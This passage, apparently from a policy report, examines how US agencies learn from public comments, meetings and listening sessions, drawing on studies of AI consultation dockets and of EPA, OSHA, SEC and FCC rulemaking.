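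Individual letters are also not always independent. In one AI docket, an animation artist and the owner of a small animation business sent letters that share almost all their wording, including a sentence about how hard the writer had worked to build a career. Both writers may have been sincere, but an official who has read one letter learns little more from the other.

The replies on the Action Plan show a similar split between individuals and organisations. In *Whose Voice Counts?*, Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026) compared what different types of respondents discussed, using topic modelling, which clusters words that tend to appear together. Individuals wrote mostly about AI's effects on people's lives, while other respondents focused more on how to develop the technology. The finished plan's topics were closest to the private sector's.

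The match is suggestive, but it covers only topics, and two letters can use the same words about copyright while asking for opposite things. The president had also ordered a plan for AI dominance two weeks before anyone could reply to the request, so the government and the companies may have started out with similar priorities. The comparison shows whose concerns the plan resembled, but not whether the letters influenced it.

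### Who supplies evidence

The largest study of evidence in AI submissions, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), covers 40 consultation dockets from 10 federal agencies. The researchers searched the Federal Register for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "open weight model", and from 208 results kept the dockets that were strongly related to AI and had led to a government response such as guidance or a report. These dockets contained 13,698 comments, and the researchers filed freedom-of-information requests for 146 comments that agencies had not made public.

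They then dropped 10,452 comments shorter than two pages. Individuals wrote 8,327 of these, and most of the rest were form letters. They also removed near-duplicates, files without readable text, and all attachments after the first. This left 2,664 comments, about a fifth of the original total. Businesses wrote 709 of them, more than any other group.

To find the sources that each comment cited, the researchers converted the comments to text and gave them to Gemini 2.5 Flash, with separate instructions for links, footnotes and reference lists. They checked the results against 101 comments they had marked up by hand. Between 80 and 82 percent of the citation sentences, links and references the model returned were correct, and it found 81 to 90 percent of those it should have found. These errors matter for comparisons between groups only if the model did worse on some groups than on others,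 which could happen if, say, universities format their references more consistently than companies do.

The comments cited 26,540 sources. Websites made up 54 percent of these, research articles 20 percent, government resources 19 percent and legal sources 6 percent. The researchers sorted most of the sources with fixed rules, such as counting any address ending in ".gov" as a government resource. For 2,714 sources that the rules could not classify, they used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to search the web, and kept the 1,355 answers that it marked as high confidence. They checked 623 of these answers by hand and found 620 correct.

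Longer comments tend to contain more citations, so Tran and colleagues used a regression model that compares comments of equal length. The model also accounts for the habits of particular organisations and differences between dockets. A typical business comment had about four citations. A university comment of the same length had 2.4 times as many, and a comment from a civil society organisation had 2.3 times as many. Doubling a comment's length multiplied its expected citations by about 2.4.

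The table below shows the comparison by type of source, based on a second model. A business comment of the same length counts as 1, and an asterisk marks a difference from business that could easily be due to chance.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Government resources | Legal sources | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 | 8.16 | 1.59* | 1.19* | 1.52* |
| Civil society | 2.32 | 3.39 | 2.04 | 2.20 | 2.55 |
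| Government | 2.15 | 5.57 | 3.41 | 2.84* | 1.63* |
| Trade body or coalition | 1.67 | 1.13* | 2.29 | 3.33 | 1.73 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

Universities cited far more research than businesses did, plausibly between about 4.6 and 14.6 times as much. For other types of source, they cited only slightly more than businesses, and that difference may not be real. Civil society organisations cited more of every type of source than businesses did. Trade bodies cited research about as often as businesses, but cited over three times as many legal sources. Companies may be leaving legal argument to the associations that represent them. If so, company letters alone understate how much legal argument industry submits.

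About 42 percent of the citations to research articles (1,867 of 4,451) were to preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review when the comment arrived. No type of commenter relied on preprints significantly more than another after the researchers adjusted for comment length and differences between organisations. Of the 921 different preprints, 401 later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. Preprints are normal in AI research, and officials are less likely to know recent papers than older ones. Consultations can therefore help officials find new work quickly, although they have to judge its quality themselves.

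### Citing one's own work

Health researchers had found that food companies relied on their own evidence more than other commenters did. Tran and colleagues therefore expected AI businesses to cite themselves unusually often, but they found no reliable difference between types of commenter. Just over half of the 779 commenters in this part of the study cited their own organisation's work at least once. But the 38 who did so most often (the top 5 percent) made 54.8 percent of all 3,817 self-citations, about 55 each. These 38 were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade bodies or coalitions.

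Some of this concentration presumably arises because a few organisations write long comments on many dockets, but that does not seem to explain all of it. Even after the researchers allowed for length and total citations, organisations of the same type differed greatly in how often they cited themselves, with some doing so at almost six times the typical rate.

About 16 percent of the research articles that businesses cited were their own, compared with 40 percent for universities. These figures contradict the researchers' statement, in their discussion, that business commenters refer to their own research most often. Businesses did cite preprints more often when citing their own research, with preprints making up 64 percent of these self-citations, against 39 percent for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 self-citations, and the researchers present the finding as a subject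 for further study.

Self-citation is also hard to interpret as a sign of bias. A university laboratory or company that has measured how often a medical AI system makes mistakes should cite its own measurements, particularly if nobody else has made any. An agency needs to know whether it can see the data and whether the organisation left out less favourable results, but it cannot learn either from a count of self-citations.

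### Does this count against information capture?

Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture. Their evidence counts against one version of that idea, in which companies overwhelm officials with references to studies, because business comments contain unusually few references.

The case against other versions of information capture is weaker. Information capture is partly about volume, which the main comparison excludes by holding length constant. An industry that sends more and longer comments could still take up most of an official's time, even with fewer footnotes per page. The researchers also counted citations only in submitted comments, so they could not tell whether smaller groups had given up as the record grew.

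Citations are also a poor measure of knowledge, because a developer has nothing to cite for an unpublished fact, such as how often its system fails at a particular hospital. The medical AI developer described earlier, which sent logs of 200 past malfunctions, might have cited nothing in its covering letter, and the study's researchers would have removed the logs if they came as a second attachment. They would also have removed a nurse's one-page letter describing a new type of failure, because they excluded submissions shorter than two pages.

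The rules for extracting citations may also have made company letters look less informative than they were. A passing mention of a law or of NIST's framework counted only if it had a link, footnote or other explicit marker. AI companies publish many technical reports on their own websites, and the study would probably have classed these as websites, along with news stories and marketing pages, unless they matched an index of academic work. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know what most of the websites contained.

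Companies may have sent officials unpublished facts that researchers cannot see in the public files. NITRD says it worked to remove proprietary information before posting the replies on the Action Plan. But agencies often tell respondents to leave such information out, so there may have been little of it.

High citation counts can also overstate how much an agency learns. Government resources made up about a fifth of all the sources cited, and staff at the relevant agency had probably read many of them already. A university letter citing twenty well-known papers may teach officials less than a company letter with one new measurement. Officials still benefit when someone gathers scattered research for them, but mainly because it saves them time finding and reading it.

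The researchers also did not measure what officials did with any of the sources. Many of the dockets have not led to a regulation, so there was often no final rule to compare with the comments. A better test of learning would be to give agency staff a sample of factual claims from the submissions and ask which ones they already knew, which they later checked, and which turned out to be true. The sample should include claims from short letters and confidential material, where a count of citations misses the most.

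### Evidence from tobacco and finance

Studies of tobacco comments have compared the quality of the evidence each side used. Hemmerich, Klein and Berman (2017), in *Evidentiary Support in Public Comments to the FDA's Center for Tobacco Products*, examined key comments on whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should limit the sale of flavoured e-cigarettes. Commenters who opposed regulation more often used evidence that had not passed peer review and came from people with conflicts of interest. A study of a New Zealand consultation, *Use of supporting evidence by health and industry organisations*, found that health organisations cited independent, peer-reviewed work more often than industry did.

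AI comments may follow the same pattern, but the citation counts are not enough to show this, because Tran and colleagues did not record which policies a comment supported or who had funded the research it cited. Peer review is also a less useful marker in AI, where citing preprints is common. In New Zealand, organisations used the same evidence to support opposite policies. To know whether a citation was honest, an official would have to check how the comment used the study, and perhaps read the study itself.

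Comments on financial rules appear to serve mainly to inform agencies, rather than to threaten them with lawsuits. *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)* (Libgober and Rashin, 2023) examined 300 comments from firms and interest groups on 30 rules proposed by six financial regulators after the 2008 crisis, and classed 80 percent as purely informational. Threats to involve the courts or Congress were rare, and richer organisations made them no more often than poorer ones. Every organisation that sued after commenting had threatened to do so in its comments, though few threats seem to have led to a lawsuit.

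"Informational" here covers technical data but also descriptions of what a group prefers, so a letter that says only "our members oppose this" can qualify. Libgober and Rashin are cautious about extending their results to other fields, partly because courts may defer more to financial regulators than to other agencies. Most AI consultations have had no draft rule to challenge in court, so companies have even less reason to threaten lawsuits. Nearly all of the replies on the Action Plan might count as informational by this standard, including thousands that contained nothing new to officials.

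## Comparisons of proposed and final rules

For binding US rules, researchers can look for an effect of submissions by comparing the proposed and final texts. Counting what submissions contain cannot show what officials did with them. Researchers record what each commenter asked for, such as a longer deadline or an exemption for small firms. They then list the differences between the two texts and test whose requests match them.

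In the earlier medical AI example, a researcher would record the change from 24 hours to 72 as a success for the developer. One such case proves little. But if, across many rules, the final versions moved towards firms' requests far more often than towards those of patients' groups, that would be some evidence that firms have more influence.

Most studies that use this method cover environmental and financial rules. None of those below is about AI, and the results may not apply to AI rules. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has regulated air pollution for over fifty years and employs its own scientists, so it probably learns less from comments than an agency writing its first rule on AI would. That agency might also find it harder to notice when a comment is wrong.

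### Whether business gets more of what it asks for

Early studies found that comments changed little. In 1998 the political scientist Marissa Golden examined 11 rules from three agencies and found that comments were unlikely to lead to significant changes. Businesses had no more influence than other commenters, although agencies did seem to make a change when commenters agreed it was necessary. William West's 2004 study of 42 rules found significant changes in only 16, and it was not clear that comments had caused even those. Both studies, reviewed in Shapiro's *When Will They Listen?* (2013), combined agencies' written explanations of their rules with interviews of officials.

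By contrast, *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) found that business commenters had important influence over the final rules, while other commenters did not. The study analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001. Business had more influence when it submitted a larger share of the comments.

These rules attracted only around 50 comments each, which may explain part of the advantage. A trade body has staff who read obscure proposals, and on some rules perhaps nobody wrote in to disagree. McKay and Yackee found in a related study that when both sides commented, the side that sent more substantive comments was more likely to get its way. This is consistent with firms winning partly because their opponents lack the resources to take part. In *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations*, Yackee (2006) analysed 1,444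 interest group comments on 40 rules and found that attention from Congress limited the groups' influence.

Wagner, Barnes and Peters studied 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution and found that changes were four times as likely to favour business as anyone else. Whether this shows favouritism depends on how many requests each side made. Suppose firms made 400 requests and environmental groups made 100, and EPA granted a quarter of each. It would make 100 changes for firms and 25 for environmental groups, a ratio of four to one. The public might still object, because the rules would have moved towards industry. But since officials would already be treating both sides equally, the agency could fix that only by getting more people to take part.

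In 2002, Nixon, Howard and DeWitt found little evidence that business had more influence than others at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. Later work mostly supports Yackee and Yackee. Kinnard (2026) reviews it in *Why Comment?* and describes the common finding as being that agencies respond more to well-resourced interest groups.

Business therefore probably has an advantage on many rules, but comparing the texts cannot show why. Shapiro suggests that firms may have captured officials, or may send more useful comments because they have better information. Agencies might also propose stricter rules than they want so that they can make concessions later. Of these explanations, only better information would involve learning.

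### Which requests succeed

In the new part of the same study, Shapiro looked at what commenters wanted and how they argued for it. The sample was 12 rules with large economic effects, from seven agencies, on subjects such as lead in the air, construction cranes and cigarette warnings. The rules drew an average of 1,126 comments each. Two research assistants read the preambles, the explanations that agencies publish with their final rules, and recorded 708 issues that commenters had raised. For each issue, they noted what the commenters wanted and whether the agency agreed.

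Agencies agreed with commenters on 42 percent of the issues. Shapiro's abstract describes this as the share on which agencies made changes, but that share was about 38 percent. In 9 percent of the cases where they agreed, agencies did not change the rule, because they thought the proposal already covered the point or because the law did not allow the change.

Agencies agreed with 54 percent of requests to clarify a passage, 41 percent of requests for less regulation and 35 percent of requests for more. The difference between the last two figures could easily be due to chance. It made no difference whether one commenter or several had raised an issue, which supports the view that agencies do not treat comments as votes.

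A clarification can matter a great deal to a firm that has to comply with the rule. But when an agency rewrites a confusing sentence about cranes, it has learned how people read its draft and may not have learned anything about cranes. Clarifications, the changes commenters can get most easily, are therefore weak evidence that consultation teaches an agency about its subject.

Agencies agreed with only 6 of 42 objections to their legal authority. Shapiro had expected them to give way on such objections to avoid losing in court. Agencies probably check their legal powers before they propose a rule, so they rarely learn anything new from a letter on the subject. Comparisons of proposed and final rules also miss comments that persuaded an agency to abandon a rule. An agency that accepts that it has no power to issue a rule will withdraw the proposal, which leaves no final rule to study.

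Relying on preambles is a further weakness because officials decide how to group the comments into issues and describe their own reasons for each change. They can merge an awkward point into an easier one, or thank commenters for a change the officials had already planned. Shapiro also left out four rules with more than 2,500 comments each because coding them would have taken too long, so some of the most contested rules are missing.

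### Mass comment campaigns

*Lost in the flood?* (Balla, Beck and colleagues, 2022) examined 1,049 mass comment campaigns during 22 EPA rulemakings between 2012 and 2017. A table based on an earlier version of the study, in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns?*, lists 411 campaigns by environmental groups and 198 by agriculture, energy and other industries. The average campaign letter was 223 words long.

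EPA mentioned campaigns in its responses, but less often than it mentioned other comments. Its final rules generally did not match the changes commenters had asked for, especially those requested by campaigns. Balla and colleagues think the reason is mainly legal, because agencies must consider relevant material and campaign letters contain little of it.

Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence* objects to comparing form letters with technical comments, because one organisation often sends both. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, has lawyers who write long comments and a digital team that collects signatures, which may be meant to help the lawyers. Judge-Lord therefore groups organisations into coalitions that want the same outcome, and asks whether coalitions with a campaign succeed more often. *Policy Influence* finds little evidence that the campaigns directly helped.

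Campaigns may still influence rules through Congress. Judge-Lord found that members of Congress were more likely to get involved in a rule when advocacy groups had mobilised the public, and that coalitions backed by more members of Congress had more success. One example is the Federal Trade Commission's "Do Not Call" rule, which restricted telemarketing. The draft drew thousands of supportive comments, some encouraged by consumer groups. Officials said afterwards that the response had "scared off" members of Congress whom the industry was relying on to block the rule. The following year Congress passed a law confirming the agency's authority.

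In general, though, members of Congress disproportionately side with coalitions led by business, so their pressure does not favour the groups that run most of the campaigns, which are mainly public interest groups. When the Federal Trade Commission proposed rules for undertakers and used-car dealers, members soon learned how many of both were in their districts, and Congress made the agency back down.

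These comparisons don't settle whether campaigns work, because groups choose when to run them. A group that campaigns only when it expects to lose will have a poor record even if every campaign helps a little. Campaigning only when it expects to win will make a group look effective even if its campaigns do nothing.

Officials can also learn from a campaign how many people care about a rule and how strongly, which Judge-Lord calls political information, without learning about the technology. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator of loans and banking, has written that a rough count of letters for and against may show public interest in a topic, but that it must base its decisions on the facts and the law.

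### Acknowledgement without change

Some researchers measure a comment's influence by counting how often the agency cites it in the final rule. This is much easier than comparing the texts of the proposed and final rules, but it is often misleading. Alexander Love's *Hearing, not heeding* (2026) tracks changes in the binding text of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) reports that Love found no responsive change for about two-thirds of comment citations. Even the remaining third may overstate the influence of comments, because some of those changes would have happened anyway.

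However, people who support a proposal get what they want if the agency leaves it alone, so a citation without a change doesn't always mean that the agency rejected the comment. In 2021, for example, the SEC proposed that companies should disclose more about purchases of their own shares. Kinnard describes how two senators and the consumer group Public Citizen supported a requirement for companies to explain why they were buying. The US Chamber of Commerce and others wanted weaker disclosure requirements, but the SEC kept them largely as proposed and cited the senators and Public Citizen in the final rule. The senators' comment may have helped to prevent the SEC from weakening the requirements.

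The length of an agency's reply is also a poor sign of agreement. In Shapiro's data, agencies used an average of 552 words to reject a legal objection, compared with 207 for other objections. A few very long replies account for the difference. Agencies therefore wrote most about some of the comments they were least likely to accept, presumably because they expected to have to defend their answers in court.

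Kinnard studied letters from members of Congress to the SEC between 2010 and 2022. The SEC did not cite committee chairs and members of the majority party more than others, although they have the most power to punish the agency. It did cite longer letters more often. Kinnard reads this as evidence that the SEC responds to useful information more than to power. That may be right, but longer letters also give officials more points to answer, so the SEC would cite them more often even if its staff learned nothing from them.

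Environmental justice, the concern that pollution falls unfairly on poor and minority communities, also shows the difference between acknowledgement and change. Judge-Lord reports in the *Conclusion* to the same work that agencies are much more likely to discuss it when commenters raise it. But in a random sample of 182 rulemakings, described in *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking*, local environmental justice groups and tribal governments were among the least likely to get the substance of what they asked for. A study that searched final rules for the words "environmental justice" would have counted many of these cases as successes.

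### What happens to individual requirements

A final rule may contain hundreds of requirements, and an agency can change one without changing the others. Some researchers have therefore started to track individual obligations, such as a deadline or a duty to monitor emissions.

Leahey (2026), in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, used a program to extract obligations from 954 pairs of proposed and final rules. Only 32 percent of the proposed obligations survived in recognisable form. About 13,700 disappeared, while about 2,050 survived with changes. Leahey concludes that rulemaking works more like a filter that removes many proposed obligations altogether than like line-by-line editing.

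This conclusion depends heavily on when the program treats two sentences as the same. Fan and Yao measured similarity of meaning with a language model and found that EPA dropped only 1.6 percent of the obligations in their sample. The two studies cover different agencies and years, but much of the gap probably comes from how each study matched sentences. Leahey acknowledges that the program counts an obligation as gone if the agency has rewritten it enough. Fan and Yao's method may make the opposite mistake, since two different monitoring duties in one rule can sound alike.

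Fan and Yao chose 36 EPA rulemakings, favouring those that had attracted a lot of attention, and could extract proposed obligations from 29 of them. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 to verify the 12,243 obligations and to decide which comments addressed each one. They also judged a sample of 100 pairs of comments and obligations by hand, without seeing the model's answers, and their judgments mostly matched those answers.

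Comments addressed only 684 of the obligations, or 5.6 percent. Five or more commenters addressed 168 of these. EPA revised 69.0 percent of those 168 and 51.5 percent of the rest. Letter-writing campaigns do not explain the gap of 17.5 percentage points, because it grew to 21 points when Fan and Yao counted each cluster of near-identical letters once.

It would be natural to conclude that comments lead to revisions. But a gap of this size can appear even if comments have no effect at all. The numbers in this table are invented:

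| Invented example | Heavily addressed obligations revised | Other obligations revised |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 60 of 80 (75%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Rule B | 9 of 20 (45%) | 36 of 80 (45%) |
| Both rules together | 69 of 100 (69%) | 51 of 100 (51%) |

Within each rule, the agency revised obligations that many comments addressed exactly as often as the others. The gap in revision rates appears only when a researcher combines the data from the two rules. Rule A might have been a rushed draft on a controversial subject, so it attracted more comments and needed more changes. Most of the heavily addressed obligations are in Rule A, so they share its high revision rate.

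To deal with this problem, Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rulemaking. The odds that EPA would revise a heavily addressed obligation were 1.54 times the odds for other obligations, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.83 to 2.87, so the true association could be slightly negative, zero or quite strong. In the invented table, the pattern vanished within rules, but Fan and Yao had too few heavily addressed obligations to tell whether theirs did. Shapiro's comparisons also combine issues from 12 different rules, so differences between the rules may explain some of those results.

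Most of EPA's revisions were to obligations that no comment addressed. Comments addressed 684 obligations, and even if EPA had revised all of them, they would make up only about a tenth of everything it revised. Of the 210 obligations that EPA dropped, only three had drawn any comment. Fan and Yao take this as evidence against the view that comments are a main cause of revisions, and suggest that internal reconsideration, lawsuits, legal deadlines and White House review may matter more.

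This evidence is weaker than it looks because Fan and Yao could not read many of the comments. In their wider collection of EPA comments, 57 percent consisted only of an attached file, and they recovered just 1,634 attachments from the rulemakings they studied. Organisations often send detailed, clause-by-clause comments as attachments, so some of the obligations that seem to have drawn no comment may have been discussed in long letters that the researchers never processed.

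A comment can also affect obligations that it does not mention. If a trade body persuades EPA to change the definition of a "small boiler", the agency may have to adjust thirty inspection and reporting duties that depend on the definition. A method that matches comments to single obligations would record those revisions as unrelated to any comment.

Fan and Yao also compared obligations that commenters supported with those they opposed. EPA revised 62.3 percent of the obligations that at least one commenter opposed and 68.3 percent of those that at least one supported, a difference that could be due to chance. If agencies revised obligations simply because commenters opposed them, the rate should be clearly higher for opposed obligations. But some obligations had both supporters and opponents, and counting them in both groups makes a real difference harder to detect.

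Their result on organisations is less secure. Among obligations that many comments addressed, organisations made up most of the commenters for 87 percent of those that EPA only reworded and 57 percent of those that it changed in substance. This is weak evidence that organisations get small edits while individuals get real changes, because only 15 obligations were in the reworded group. The researchers also had to guess from the titles of comments which commenters were organisations, since the public data leave out organisations' names. When they guessed more strictly, organisations were in the majority for only 4 of 111 obligations, too few for any comparison. There was also no clear difference within individual rulemakings.

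Fan and Yao checked by hand how well their program distinguished substantive changes from rewording. It did badly, missing about half of the substantive changes, often because EPA had changed only a few important words. If an agency changes "24 hours" to "72 hours" and leaves the rest of the sentence alone, a program that measures similarity will score the two versions as almost identical. This problem doesn't affect the main comparison of 69.0 and 51.5 percent, which measures only whether EPA revised an obligation at all.

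### Changes in the research an agency cites

Of these studies, *Public Comments' Influence on Science Use in U.S. Rulemaking* (Desmarais, Hird and Costa, 2019) comes closest to measuring learning, because it looks at an agency's evidence instead of its rule. It examines a major EPA proposal on air pollution. Before issuing such a rule, EPA publishes a regulatory impact analysis, which estimates the costs and benefits and cites the research behind the estimates. The study tracks how the cited research changed after the comments came in. It then measures how similar the wording of each comment was to the research, to see whose comments the changes followed.

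Members of Congress and industry groups had the strongest effect on which research EPA used. Tracking which research EPA used could identify a case in which the agency took a new study seriously but left its rule unchanged, which a comparison of proposed and final texts would record as a failure.

If EPA adds a study to its analysis, that does not prove the agency learned from it. Staff may have found the study convincing, or the agency's lawyers may have wanted to show a court that it had dealt with industry's best evidence. The strong effect of Congress makes the second explanation hard to dismiss, since members of Congress are not obvious sources of new science, although their letters may pass on research from others. The study might also be poor, in which case citing it could make the agency's picture less accurate. And the results come from a single rule at an agency that has far more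 experience with pollution science than any agency has with AI.

The same approach could work for AI where an agency publishes its evidence before and after a consultation. A researcher could check whether new sources appeared in the second version, who sent them, and whether staff examined the underlying data or only added a reference.

### Other reasons why a rule changes or stays the same

None of these studies can compare the final rule with the one the agency would have issued without the comments. Officials keep working on a rule during the comment period. They may find their own mistakes, receive new test results or get a new boss, and any of these can lead to a change that a commenter also happened to request.

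Agencies also anticipate comments. Suppose officials know that the medical AI developer will object to a 24-hour deadline, so they propose 72 hours. The developer writes in support, the text stays the same and a researcher finds no influence. Now suppose officials want 72 hours all along, but propose 24 so they can concede later. The developer objects, the deadline moves and the researcher finds strong influence. The final rule is the same in both cases, and the researcher is wrong in both. Private contact before the proposal would also hide influence, since a firm that has already shaped the draft has little left to ask for.

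White House review can also change the text. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews significant rules before agencies issue them, and outside groups can lobby it. Haeder and Yackee found that more lobbying was associated with more extensive changes to rules, and that the process tended to favour business, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms That Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway*. The center campaigns for stronger regulation, so its summary may stress the findings that suit it. Still, when a firm both sends a comment and meets OIRA, the meeting may be what changed the rule, but a researcher comparing only the proposed and final texts would credit the comment.

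Even when a comment certainly caused a change, researchers cannot distinguish learning from influence using only the text of the rules. They would need the staff's working papers from before and after the comment arrived, which the Federal Register does not publish.

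## Meetings, partnerships and listening sessions: interviews, surveys and records

Agency staff often talk to outsiders for months or years before publishing a draft rule. In the earlier example, executives of the medical AI developer met officials nine times. If those meetings took place before the draft appeared, they might not show up in the docket or in a comparison of the draft and final rules. To learn what happened, a researcher needs the agency's meeting log or an account from someone who attended.

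### Contact outside the comment period

Agencies have good reasons to talk to people early. Staff may be unable to write a workable draft without facts that only firms, unions or other agencies have. The final rule has to stay close to the draft, so finding problems beforehand is safer. Few people in the agency want to reopen the main decisions after years of analysis and negotiation.

*Deliberative Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2021) reviews earlier research on this stage. West found that most people who help develop a draft do so at the agency's invitation. For the 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution discussed above, industry contacted the agency an average of 84 times per rule before the draft appeared, while public interest groups were largely absent. Kimberly Krawiec, a legal scholar, found extensive early contact between regulators and the financial industry over the Volcker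 Rule, which limits banks' trading for their own profit. Krawiec also described the industry's interests as unified, which suggests that regulators could not rely on one bank to correct another.

Contact also continues after the final rule. Agencies revise their rules frequently, and about two-thirds of the revisions involve no formal opportunity to comment.

Some rules have no comment stage to study. In *Access Denied*, Minovi (2025) counted roughly 600 final rules from six US science agencies in the first six months of the second Trump administration, of which 182 bypassed notice and comment. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which published the count, campaigns against the administration's policies, and agencies have always issued some routine rules without notice and comment. Still, anyone who influenced the drafting of those 182 rules must have done so outside the comment process.

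Meeting logs can show who had access and when, but they rarely show what anyone said. Interviews and surveys can fill that gap if people remember accurately and speak frankly about their own decisions.

### The records of three US agencies

Wagner, West and their colleagues examined 125 rules from the early 1980s to 2009. Of these, 38 were EPA rules requiring firms to test chemicals, 39 were workplace rules from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), and 48 were broadcasting rules from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The team catalogued every entry in the docket indexes, including those for letters, phone calls and meetings. Law students then read the preambles and recorded which comments each agency had accepted. The team also wrote a dozen case studies.

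| | EPA | OSHA | FCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded participation before the draft | 55% | 21% | 9% |
| During the comment stage | 16% | 68% | 38% |
| After the comment stage | 29% | 11% | 53% |
| Comments from companies and trade bodies | 89% | 68% | 67% |
| Direction of changes, where coders could tell | 91% weaker | 51% stricter, 42% weaker | About two-thirds towards less regulation |

OSHA's comment stage includes its public hearings, and the FCC's last stage includes a round in which participants reply to one another. The share of FCC comments from companies and trade bodies excludes comments on two rules that attracted thousands of letters from individuals.

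EPA's position was the most like that of an agency dealing with AI developers, because the firms knew much more about their products than officials did. One career official told the researchers that companies knew substantially more about their own chemicals than EPA's toxicologists did, because they had developed them. Agency scientists therefore talked to the firms often to understand the toxicology. This is direct testimony that officials learned something from private contact, which counting comments could not have shown.

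The EPA and industry also negotiated through this contact. In all three case studies, the agency either relied on industry to develop the draft or worked it out with industry in meetings and exchanges of text. The average rule involved 28 recorded contacts before the draft, eight comments on it and 15 contacts afterwards. By these averages, 84 percent of the contact fell outside the comment period, although the article's text gives 87 percent.

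Hardly anyone else took part. Public interest groups were absent from 31 of the 38 rules at every stage, and competing groups did not disagree on any issue that commenters raised. The rules were highly technical, generally cost industry less than $10 million each and attracted virtually no news coverage, so a charity with a few staff had little reason to choose one of them over a better-known dispute. Smaller groups stayed away, as the theory of participation predicts, even though there was no large volume of paperwork to deter them.

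It is harder to tell whether the private contact changed the rules. At the comment stage, EPA rejected 56 percent of comments and accepted 24 percent, with the rest unclear. The rejections could mean that EPA was independent of industry. In one case, a large team of agency scientists decided that a test rule needed to be stricter. EPA tightened the draft it had developed with industry, then rejected the firms' objections. But firms may also have won most of what they wanted before the draft appeared, leaving only their weaker requests for the comment stage. Wagner and colleagues cannot tell which explanation is right because there is no earlier text to compare with the draft. Firms challenged the substance of only three of the 38 rules in court, which is consistent with either explanation.

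OSHA did much more of its work in public. At its hearings, witnesses gave evidence and faced questions from the agency's lawyers and other participants, and another round of written submissions followed. The asbestos hearing lasted three weeks and produced a record of about 55,000 pages. At least one labour group still commented on 87 percent of OSHA's rules, and more of the changes made the rules stricter than weaker, even though industry sent most of the comments. This suggests that a huge record alone does not drive out smaller groups, although unions are better funded than most charities and their members' lives were at stake.

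One of OSHA's safety rules is an unusually clear example of an agency learning from testimony. OSHA had proposed that builders could attach loads such as scaffolding to an unfinished concrete structure if the project's engineer or architect approved. Expert witnesses persuaded OSHA that, in practice, neither was likely to take structural loads into account, so the final rule instead required approval from someone "qualified in structural design."

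Elsewhere in the same rule, unions and employers agreed on how tall a free-standing masonry wall could be before it needed support. OSHA accepted their compromise, although it differed from the proposal and from the testimony of the agency's own expert witnesses. The two sides may have known things the experts didn't, but OSHA could also have accepted the compromise just to avoid a fight. This makes it much weaker evidence of learning than the change about structural loads.

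OSHA accepted nearly two comments for every one it rejected on its safety rules, but it rejected most comments on its health rules, such as limits on exposure to toxic substances. Wagner and colleagues suggest that companies and workers know more than OSHA about equipment and working practices, but that the agency's scientists have already studied the health risks closely by the time it publishes a draft. An AI regulator might see the same difference. For example, a hospital could probably teach it more about how tired staff respond to an automated warning than about how to calculate an error rate.

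### What the logs leave out

OSHA's formaldehyde rule shows how misleading a docket can be. In the early 1980s, while the agency was deciding whether to issue an emergency standard, a senior official in its health standards directorate met monthly with a lawyer for the industry's trade association. Unions asked for meetings several times and received no reply. None of the industry meetings appears in the docket index, and researchers learned of them from reports in the trade press.

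If the private meetings helped the industry, the benefit may have been several years of delay. OSHA turned down the unions' request for an emergency standard, and the final rule did not appear until December 1987. The industry did not do especially well in the rule's preamble, where OSHA rejected its comments about as often as it accepted them, but accepted comments from academics and non-profit groups far more often than it rejected them. Comparing the draft with the final rule would not reveal any benefit the industry gained from the delay.

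Gaps in the logs also make the three agencies hard to compare. Since 1983, EPA's policy has been to record written contacts and any conversations that influence a decision. OSHA logged much less of its early contact. The FCC's recording duties begin only when a proceeding receives a docket number, so the low figure for contact before its drafts may partly reflect missing records. Critics of the FCC complain that firms with more resources get more access, and that their summaries of late meetings can be vague.

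Companies often opposed each other at the FCC, which gave it an advantage that the other two mostly lacked. In one proceeding, the FCC needed a model to predict the strength of television signals, because viewers with a weak signal could buy certain satellite services. Different assumptions about hills and vegetation would move customers between broadcasters and satellite companies, so each side had a reason to look for mistakes in the other's figures, and the expertise to find them. AI developers may all want the same rule, but a dispute between them and the hospitals that buy their systems might help officials in the same way.

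### What officials say persuades them

Officials' own accounts can be more encouraging than the records. For example, *How can academic researchers more effectively contribute to environmental toxicology*, an article for scientists, reports that regulators find data, technical recommendations and testimony particularly effective. This is plausible and fits the OSHA case about concrete.

But self-reports probably make the process look better than it is. Officials asked what changes a rule have an obvious reason to name good evidence ahead of a senator's phone call or the fear of a lawsuit. Those who agree to answer may also be the ones who found consultation worthwhile. And people often misjudge what influenced them. For example, few officials would name Congress as a source of new science, even though it apparently affected EPA's research in the air pollution case discussed earlier.

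Survey researchers would learn more by asking officials to name the last fact they learned from a comment, who sent it and what they did to check it than by asking whether comments are useful.

### Who listening sessions are for

Written consultation suits people who can make legal or technical arguments. Holm and Goodwin (2025), in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, draw on the work of the political scientists Bruce Williams and Albert Matheny, who distinguish technical arguments, arguments about how to balance competing interests, and stories about how a policy affects a particular community. Companies and large campaign groups are good at the first two. Other people mostly have stories, and judges rarely fault an agency for ignoring those stories.

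Officials can learn more from a story in a listening session than in a letter because they can ask about it. Suppose a nurse writes to complain that an AI system for detecting sepsis is "useless at night". In a meeting, an official could ask why, and might find out that the system depends on blood tests that the laboratory doesn't process until morning. The nurse may not have realised that this detail mattered, and the developer may not have known it.

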